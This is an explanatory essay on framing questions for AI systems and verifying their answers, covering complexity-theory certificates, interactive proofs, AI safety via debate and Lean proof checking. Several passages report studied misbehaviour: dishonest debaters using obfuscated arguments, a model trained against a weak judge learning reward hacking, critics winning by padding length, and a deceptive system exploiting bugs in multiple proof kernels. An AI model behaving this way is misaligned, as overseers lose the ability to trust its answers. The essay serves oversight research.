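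Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at noticing what is missing from a question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems with exactly one necessary fact removed and had them choose which question to ask from a list. The models did well on school arithmetic. On logic and planning problems they chose correctly only 40–50% of the time, and they often failed on problems that they could solve when nothing was missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no good direct answer, some because they were underspecified. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at holding back from answering. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well ask more often. But solving a complete problem and noticing that a problem is incomplete seem to be partly separate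 skills, so a model that is very good at the first may not be good at the second.

### Four remedies and what they cost

The asker can tell the system to ask clarifying questions before it answers. This takes time and works only if she can answer them. A mathematician can easily answer "Do you want to allow an outside force?", but a patient deciding whether to have an operation may be unable to say how much pain a year of life is worth to her. The system will also ask only about the gaps it notices in the original question.

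A user can ask the system to restate her question, which takes one extra message. A restatement is good for exposing ambiguous terms, provided the system doesn't just repeat them. "You want to know whether the bridge is safe" doesn't show what the system takes "safe" to mean. To avoid this, she can ask it not to reuse her wording and to give one example of a reply that would answer the question and one of a reply that wouldn't. A restatement is less useful for finding a missing constraint. If she forgot to mention that people should be able to stay in the district, an accurate restatement will omit it too.

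A third remedy is to ask for answers under several readings of the question. *CondAmbigQA* (Zongxi Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models answered ambiguous questions more accurately when they first identified the conditions under which each answer holds. OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale. According to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and its announcement stated plainly which of them the proof established. The work used about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars.

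Most questions take far less work to answer, but the number of readings grows quickly. A question with three doubtful points, each with two possible meanings, has eight readings, and every further point doubles the number. The asker still has to work out what she meant in order to choose among the answers, but comparing two concrete answers is often easier than spotting the ambiguity in advance. For example, a traveller who hears "Yes, the bus goes there, but the last one tonight has left" knows at once which half she wanted.

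The last remedy is to put the question in a formal language such as Lean, in which every term has an exact definition. This makes the question unambiguous, but someone still has to check that the translation matches what the asker meant, and the software can't do that. Hindustan Times noted that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. James Maynard made the same point about the Riemann proof in a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, warning that one has to be careful that Lean "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving".

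Translation errors can be small. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because subtraction has to return a natural number and none are negative. A person who writes a minus sign out of habit may state something quite different from what she meant. Leaving out a condition can be worse. If somebody translated C into Lean and forgot to require a smooth force, a system could prove the result in a few lines with a force that switches on abruptly, and the proof would pass every check.

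Many experts have already compared the formal version of a famous problem with the original. Nobody has done this for a new question, and outside mathematics there is often no exact form to translate it into. Exactness also doesn't help someone who is asking about the wrong thing. Statement C is precise, but many mathematicians wanted a different question answered.

### Testing a question before asking it

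A short procedure can combine the tests for the four faults. Suppose a town council wants to ask a system, "Is the old bridge safe?"

1. **Write down what the answer is for.** The council has to decide whether a school bus may use the bridge this winter. A general verdict on the bridge is only a proxy for that, so the question should be about the bus.
2. **Replace ambiguous terms and value words.** The town has two old bridges, so the council names the one on Mill Lane. It replaces "safe" with "less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapse".
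3. **Look for a bad answer that fits the wording.** "Yes, if the bus is empty" would fit, so the council adds the weight of the bus with forty children on board.
4. **List the possible answers.** At least one must be true, and no two should be true together unless the council is happy to get either. Statements A and C of the Navier–Stokes problem fail the second part.
5. **Have someone else restate the question in different words.** A colleague, or a fresh session of the system, takes it to be about a single crossing. The council meant two a day until March.
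6. **Decide what to do after each possible answer.** If the bus will take the other road whatever the answer is, there is no need to ask.

The question is now, "If a school bus weighing 12 tonnes with forty children on board crosses the Mill Lane bridge twice a day until the end of March, is the chance that the bridge collapses in that time less than one in a million?" It is much longer than the original, and the council had to choose the one-in-a-million figure itself.

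## Checking an answer without deriving it

Suppose the system tells the town council that the Mill Lane bridge isn't safe for the school bus because the third girder from the east bank has rusted through. An inspector can check this in ten minutes with a torch and a hammer, even if she would never have thought to look there. If the system says the bridge is safe, she has no single thing to look at, because a safe bridge has no serious fault anywhere and she can't inspect every place where one might be.

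How hard an answer is to check therefore depends on what evidence could support it, as well as on how hard it was to find. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1970s, and their results allow a rough ordering of questions, from the easiest to check, where the evidence fits on one line, to the hardest, which nothing available today would settle.

### Answers that come with a certificate

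The factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 isn't prime, and they are quicker to check than to find. The gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. A computer could multiply its two factors in far less than a second, but nobody has published a method for finding them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

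Computer scientists put yes-or-no problems like this in a class called NP. A problem belongs to NP if every correct "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If *H* is the checking procedure, the answer to a question *q* is "yes" exactly when

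∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*)

or in words, when there is some certificate *x* that passes the check. For the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 89?", *x* is 83.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, so that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking it. Nobody has proved this, and it is another of the Clay Institute's seven problems. If P and NP were the same and the methods were practical, anyone who could check an answer quickly could also find it quickly, and would have little reason to ask a more capable system. (Factoring rests on an assumption of its own. It could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.)

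A question can have a short, checkable certificate for "yes" but no known equivalent for "no". Suppose a firm asks whether a van can visit its 50 shops and return in under 400 kilometres. If the answer is "yes", the system can give the route, and a clerk can add up the distances. If the answer is "no", every one of about 3 × 10⁶² possible round trips must be at least 400 kilometres long. Good software can rule out huge numbers of them at once, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would work for every set of shops.

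The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The NP genie*, carried this idea over to ordinary questions. His genie may answer only by pointing to evidence, in 1,000 characters or fewer, that would make the answer clear to every competent person who examined it. Nobody has to trust the genie. Several of the questions below come from Aaronson or his readers:

| Question that fits | What people would examine | Related question that doesn't fit |
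|---|---|---|
| Where is the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370? | The seabed at that spot | Would better radar rules have saved the passengers? |
| Where should a radio telescope point to pick up signs of alien life? | The recording | Is there no other life in the galaxy? |
| Which input makes this program crash? | The program, run on that input | Is the program free of faults? |
| Where is the manuscript of one of Sophocles' lost plays? | The manuscript | Was it his best play? |

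The genie can't support a "yes" to "Is the program free of faults?" by pointing to an example, because "yes" means that no input breaks the program. Aaronson answers that the genie's silence is still informative. If someone asks for an input that crashes the program and the genie gives none, there is none that a person could recognise. This works if the genie always finds such an input when one exists and always hands it over. A real system may be silent because it searched badly or is holding something back, so the judge can learn from its silence only as far as she already trusts it.

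Aaronson's readers found other weak points. The Ark of the Covenant was on his list, but Ernest Davis doubted that anyone who dug it up could tell it was the real one. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected that a plan for stopping climate change that people *expect* to work need not work. Some mathematical evidence is also hard to check. Aaronson pointed out that people could check a counterexample to the Riemann Hypothesis, but that a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might take far too long to verify. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. If the genie named a number that climbed forever, applying the rule to it would never settle the question.

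### Checking at random

A judge can sometimes do without a certificate by testing the answer in a way the system couldn't predict. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard example in 1977. It concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To get the entry in a given row and column of the product *AB*, one multiplies the numbers in that row of *A* by the numbers in that column of *B*, pair by pair, and adds the results.

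Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The system claims that their product is *C*, with the rows (4, 10) and (10, 21). The last entry is wrong, since 3 × 0 + 4 × 5 = 20. To test *C* without working out the product, the judge tosses a coin twice to get a vector *r* made of 0s and 1s. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* were right, the two would always agree. She is equally likely to get any of four vectors:

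| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (2, 6) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | Yes |

Half of the vectors expose the error, and at least half will expose any error in matrices of any size. Let *D* be *AB* − *C*, so that the judge is testing whether *Dr* is zero. If *D* has a non-zero entry *d* in some column, changing that column's coin from 0 to 1 changes one entry of *Dr* by *d*. That entry can't be zero both before and after the change, so at least one of each pair of vectors that differ only in that coin catches the error. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

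The test saves no work on 2 × 2 matrices. But for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take at most about 60 million. A judge who spot-checked the product by recalculating one random entry would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single wrong entry. Freivalds' test is far more likely to catch it because each round adds many entries together, and one wrong entry makes every sum that includes it wrong. But the judge has to choose *r* after the system has committed to *C*. If *r* were known in advance to be (1, 0), the system could put errors in the second column and the test would miss them.

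Mathematicians extended this idea to proofs in the early 1990s. Their PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem shows how to rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a judge can test by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. If the statement is false, she will reject the proof at least half the time, whatever the system has written, but nobody knows how to do the same for an argument in English.

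### Interrogating a stronger system

Some claims that a thing doesn't exist become checkable if the judge can ask follow-up questions. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an example involving graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. The right relabelling is a certificate that they are isomorphic, but nobody knows of a short certificate, in general, that no such relabelling exists.

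A system, called the prover, claims that two large graphs *G* and *H* are not isomorphic. The judge proceeds like this:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose *G* or *H*.
2. She relabels the dots of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She rejects the claim if the prover is wrong. Otherwise she repeats the test with fresh coin tosses.

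Suppose *G* is a ring of six dots and *H* is two separate triangles. The prover can tell whether a graph is in one piece or two however the judge shuffles the labels, so it always answers correctly. If *G* and *H* were isomorphic, a shuffled copy could have come from either one. Even an infinitely powerful prover would then have to guess, and it would guess correctly 20 times in a row less than once in a million attempts. The test is like pouring two colas out of sight to check whether someone can taste the difference. It gives the judge strong evidence that the graphs differ without showing how they differ.

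In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that IP = PSPACE, which shows how far such interrogation can go. IP is the class of problems for which a judge with polynomial time and a coin to flip can check the answer by questioning a prover she doesn't trust. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and it includes finding out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players play perfectly.

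The protection against false answers holds however powerful or dishonest the prover is. But the judge is guaranteed to accept a true answer only if the prover can calculate the replies the judge asks for, which may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the question. A superintelligent system would still be a physical machine, so it might correctly recognise that a Go position is won, having learned to do so, but be unable to do the calculations that would prove it to the judge.

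The judge also has to carry out the procedure without mistakes, which a computer can do much more reliably than a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the judge a fallible person. Its guarantees depend on per-round limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. In a made-up example, a correctly performed check passes a false claim half the time, and the person makes a mistake in one round out of ten. If every mistake lets the false claim through, the claim passes a round 55% of the time and survives 20 rounds about once in 156,000 attempts, which is still good protection. But if mistakes also make correct replies look wrong, a *true* claim passes all 20 rounds only 12% of the time, so the person would have to tolerate some failures and do more rounds. These figures no longer hold if the system can make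 the person err more often.

### Debate between two systems

Interactive proofs need a question in exact mathematical form. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that might also work in ordinary language, because a second AI system does most of the checking. Two equally capable systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

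"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller hears only one line of argument about the two places, which each debater has steered towards the weakest point in the other's case.

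The same process can reduce a huge question to a tiny one. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she says there are four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the last four numbers. She claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob picks 15–16, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge has checked four additions and now only needs to know that 15 is 3 × 5. A dispute about the numbers up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

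In the language of complexity theory, Alice's first statement *x* is a certificate, and a debate without a reply covers NP. If Bob can answer with a statement *y*, the judge can also decide questions of the form

∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means that Alice can say something that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each extra round adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play covers all of PSPACE, as interactive proofs do. But the judge in a debate doesn't need secret coins or algebra. She only has to judge the last step correctly.

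In a debate, silence about faults is also better evidence that there are none than it was with the genie. If Alice claims that a program has no faults, Bob can win by naming one input that breaks it, so he has a strong reason to mention any fault he can find. A system on its own might leave a fault out for any number of reasons.

Irving and colleagues called the mathematics an analogy and tested only a very small case. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing single pixels to a weak judge program. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

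### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which human debaters argued about physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, and could win that way. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048. An honest debater knows that the number has smaller prime factors, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but can't say which without factoring the number. If he guesses, his opponent splits that half again. Bob could catch the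 lie about the primes up to 16 only because he could count the primes in each half himself.

A judge could probably learn to distrust this trick, but honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and also depended on every step being right. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and another who says there must be one somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. There is no equivalent of Freivalds' vector to spread the error over all the steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust a complicated argument only if it is short enough for debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't rest on either kind of argument.

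Part of the problem was that the 2018 theoretical result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

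*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to avoid this problem. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim in the same way. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got its direction right. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

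Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. To keep the example simple, assume exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can say that one is false without knowing which, and give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will most likely pick a true claim, on which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range in the same way, he will be off by about 1 point in the next round. She earns very little, and her false answer to the original question loses.

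The protocol has two guarantees. For any prover, however misleading its arguments, there is an estimator that can keep the rewards for wrong answers low without using vastly more computing power than the prover. And an honest prover can win if it can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up and its argument is stable. Suppose each smaller claim in an argument has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument has stability *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) if its conclusion then has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, whatever *ε* is. For example, if two-thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so *ρ* is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 10.

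A small *ρ* matters because the theorem guarantees an honest prover a payoff of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) after *d* levels of splitting. With five levels, that is 1/4,096 for the drug studies and 1/1,000,000 for the ten-step argument. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough that their errors don't hide such a small payoff, and the computing power he needs grows with the square of that accuracy. It also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round.

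The protocol rejects a claim that has no stable argument, even if the claim is true. This is reasonable for evidence from medicine or history, where nobody should rely on a conclusion that fails if one of fifty uncertain facts is wrong. It does not help with a long mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate the whole result and a Lean file is the better certificate. The main theorem in an earlier version of the theory contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version fixes.

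### How people and models judge debates

The first large experiment with modern language models was encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't see. Two AI debaters that had the text argued for different answers, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges 76% of the time, compared with 48%. With a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, human judges were right only 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

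But these judges were missing a text that the debaters could supply. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the positive findings come from experiments of this type, which artificially withhold information from the judge. A judge facing a superintelligent system may have all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tried tasks closer to that situation, such as mathematics and programming, with weaker models judging stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's gains over a single adviser were smaller on those tasks.

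Elasky and colleagues looked for the reason with five pairs of models, using programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to test. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an objection is useful only if it is often right and the judge looks into it. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable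 difference, although in the theory they provide all of debate's power beyond a single exchange.

Human judges' existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessing claims about COVID-19 made more correct judgements overall with debate than with a single adviser. The improvement came mostly from people who already held mainstream scientific views, while sceptics did about equally well with either method.

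Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 people and ten little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single adviser didn't help. The AI judges did better or worse after a debate depending on the model:

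| Judges | Without or before the debate | With or after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% |
| AI models, in Khan and colleagues | 48% | 76% |
| People, in Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, in Carro and colleagues | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Carro and colleagues | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, in Carro and colleagues | 72.3% | 47.5% |

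The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemma, a small open model, probably isn't. The human result is a real improvement, though guessing would have scored 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the score to 65.3%. People's confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether they were right, and those who rated it at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Discussion among several copies of the same AI model was less useful. Outnumbered copies gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

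Having an opponent argue the other side doesn't fully protect judges from rhetoric, either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument shifted people's verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Debate may matter most in training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge to grade its solutions. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its grades kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the trained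 model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained with the correct answers, which a judge wouldn't have for new questions.

When Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this, but it also kept the critic from making more detailed points. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analysed debate as a learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* and found cases in which adversarial debate is not the best way for a model to learn from a judge.

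In most of these experiments the judge was not much less capable than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work that studied four kinds of oversight, including debate, and found that success rates fell as the capability gap between the overseer and the stronger system grew. All the experiments also used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed those answers to score the judges.

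### Forecasts and judgements of value

A coastal town asks the system whether the water will rise above its sea wall before 2080. The system can't offer a certificate, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. A debate could expose bad reasoning about tides and ice sheets, but two honest debaters might agree on every fact anyone can check today and still disagree about the answer.

Human experts' opinions on whether a forecast is plausible can be worthless, even for events a few weeks away. Companies often run A/B tests, showing two versions of a web page to two random groups of users to see which works better. For *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests tried to predict the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and the predictions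 they felt surest about were right 49.3% of the time, so neither their agreement nor their confidence was evidence that they were right.

The town can still make some partial checks. It can ask the system for many forecasts about the next year and compare them with what happens. If the system gives each of 100 unrelated events a 90% chance and only 75 happen, it is overconfident. A good record is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a method that works for next year's tides may fail over 50 years, and a dishonest system could be careful only where it expects the town to check. The town can also test whether the forecasts are consistent. If the system gives a 20% chance of a flood before 2060 and a 15% chance of one before 2080, at least one figure is wrong. Forecasts that pass this test may still be wrong.

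The council's one-in-a-million limit for the Mill Lane bridge raises the same difficulty on a shorter timescale. Even if the true chance of collapse this winter were one in a thousand, the bus would very probably cross safely all winter, so the council would learn almost nothing from a safe winter. The council can ask the system for the measurements and calculations behind its figure and have an engineer check them. It can also have a second system look for a fault that the first one missed. But the engineer can't confirm the final figure directly, because much of it depends on the chance that everyone has overlooked something.

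Judgements of value are even harder to check, because waiting won't help. Drake Thomas, another of Aaronson's readers, suggested asking the genie which ideas about value people would arrive at after long reflection, then seeing whether thoughtful people found the answer convincing. But an answer could convince them without being right. The holiday debate avoids this problem because the traveller is the authority on her own preferences. If she can say which of two places she prefers once she knows the relevant facts, two debaters can lead her to the best one. Nobody has that authority over, for example, whether a small risk to forty children is reason enough for a town to close a bridge that thousands of people use.

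The council can at least check the factual claims that a recommendation depends on. It can also ask, as Stephens-Davidowitz suggests, for the argument most likely to convince the council that the plan is a bad idea. And it can compare the system's advice across cases. Suppose the system recommends closing the bridge over a risk of 1 in 100,000, but would leave open a mountain road with a risk of 1 in 10,000. The council can ask what justifies the difference. The system might reply that adults choose to drive on the mountain road, while the children have no say in which way their bus goes. The council can check whether that is true, but it has to decide for itself whether having a choice justifies accepting ten times the risk.

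## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

A mathematician who asks whether a theorem is true may get a proof in Lean, which a computer can check in minutes or hours even when a person would need years to read it. The check settles only that the statement, as someone wrote it in Lean, follows from Lean's axioms. Nobody can give the council a comparable proof that closing the bridge is the right decision.

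### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. *P* and *Q* stand for any two claims, and *h* is a proof that both are true. The theorem is that "*Q* and *P*" then follows. Everything after `:=` is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "*P* and *Q*" is a pair made of a proof of *P* and a proof of *Q*. So `h.1` proves *P*, `h.2` proves *Q*, and putting them in the opposite order proves "*Q* and *P*". Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because the first place needs a proof of *Q*.

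Few people write long proofs out like this. Most use tactics, which are commands that construct parts of the proof automatically. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks the finished proof. The check is the same whether a person, a tactic or an AI system found the proof, so Lean is suitable for answers from a system that nobody has reason to trust.

Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements that proofs can use without proving them. The first makes two claims equal if each implies the other. The second allows related objects to count as the same, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. The third allows a member to be picked from any collection that isn't empty. Users can also add axioms, including false ones, or write `sorry` where a proof is missing. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a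 theorem depends on, including any added by users, and also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`.

The kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and be wrong. Someone could also redefine the natural numbers so that some other claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For famous conjectures, mathematicians can use the versions that the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, have checked. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. In words, the statement is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s*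 is 1/2. A mathematician wouldn't normally exclude 1, because the zeta function has no value there. But functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, and the exclusion makes that value irrelevant.

### Why several kernels

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 22 July 2026, release notes from Lean (2026) described one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs still worked.

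Six days later, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that did get past that procedure. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, didn't have the same bug but had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Hindustan Times says a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Checking a proof with several kernels should therefore protect well against accidental errors. It should protect less well against a very capable deceptive system, which could look for a different bug in each kernel and write a proof that exploits them all. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to trick the user.

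Additional kernels help only if they don't share each other's mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, compared 36 programs in November 2026, some of them variants of one another, in languages from Rust to COBOL. Nine accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the test. The official kernel made no mistakes. One checker, lean4lean, is a direct adaptation of the official kernel, and the Lean Kernel Arena warns that it probably shares some of its bugs. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound. (A sceptic would then want to know what had checked *that* proof.)

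For proofs from an untrusted source, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The judge first writes the statement in her own file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports it as plain data that can't run hidden code. It checks that the theorem matches the one in the judge's file, then passes the proof to the kernel. The judge still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator, and, most importantly, she has to have written the right statement.

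### Two proofs from 2026

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, after its agents worked on it for 88 hours. The agents produced a 166-page paper and a Lean formalisation, which the arena now uses as a test, together with a companion proof about fluids without friction. The official kernel accepts the code in about 11 minutes, and 26 of the other 35 programs accept it too. Eight don't finish or don't attempt the check.

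Only lean4lean rejects the code, and the arena counts this as lean4lean's error, probably correctly. A checker has to get through every step to accept a proof, but it can reject a valid one just by failing to establish that two expressions are equal. Lean4lean does this with seven of the 150 valid proofs in the test. A single rejection is still a reason to look at the step where it happened.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is much larger, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read for eight hours a day, at ten seconds a line, would need more than 16 years to finish it. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began serious work on 6 October and found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November, five days before he published the proof.

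The code proves five theorems. They cover the original hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … They don't cover the wider families of functions for which people have made similar conjectures.

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, published the result of each check along with the scripts, so that others could repeat them:

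| Check | What it rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Missing files and incomplete or broken steps | All 175,187 compiled |
| List the axioms | Uses of `sorry` and extra assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Theorems that slipped past the kernel during compilation | All 175,187 accepted |
| Check the proof with nanoda | Bugs in Lean's kernel that nanoda doesn't share | No errors in 1,484,729 declarations |
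| Compare the theorems with a separate file of statements | A valid proof of the wrong statement | All five matched, and six kernels accepted the proof |

The first four checks finished on 21 November. The comparison finished on 26 November, after a five-hour run on a much shorter version of the proof whose five statements are identical to the original ones. Rubinstein had to run it without the sandbox because his university's computers don't allow it, but Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran it with the sandbox and got the same result.

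The comparison addresses James Maynard's worry that Lean might be proving something other than what people want. The Lean and Mathlib communities had already matched the original code to Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which they put in a separate file to do this. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) gives their joint statement of 21 November in full. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The communities declared "full confidence" and said the proof met four criteria from a blog post of 12 November. The post appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody had adapted the criteria to suit his proof. By 21 November, people outside Anthropic had confirmed both the statement and the proof.

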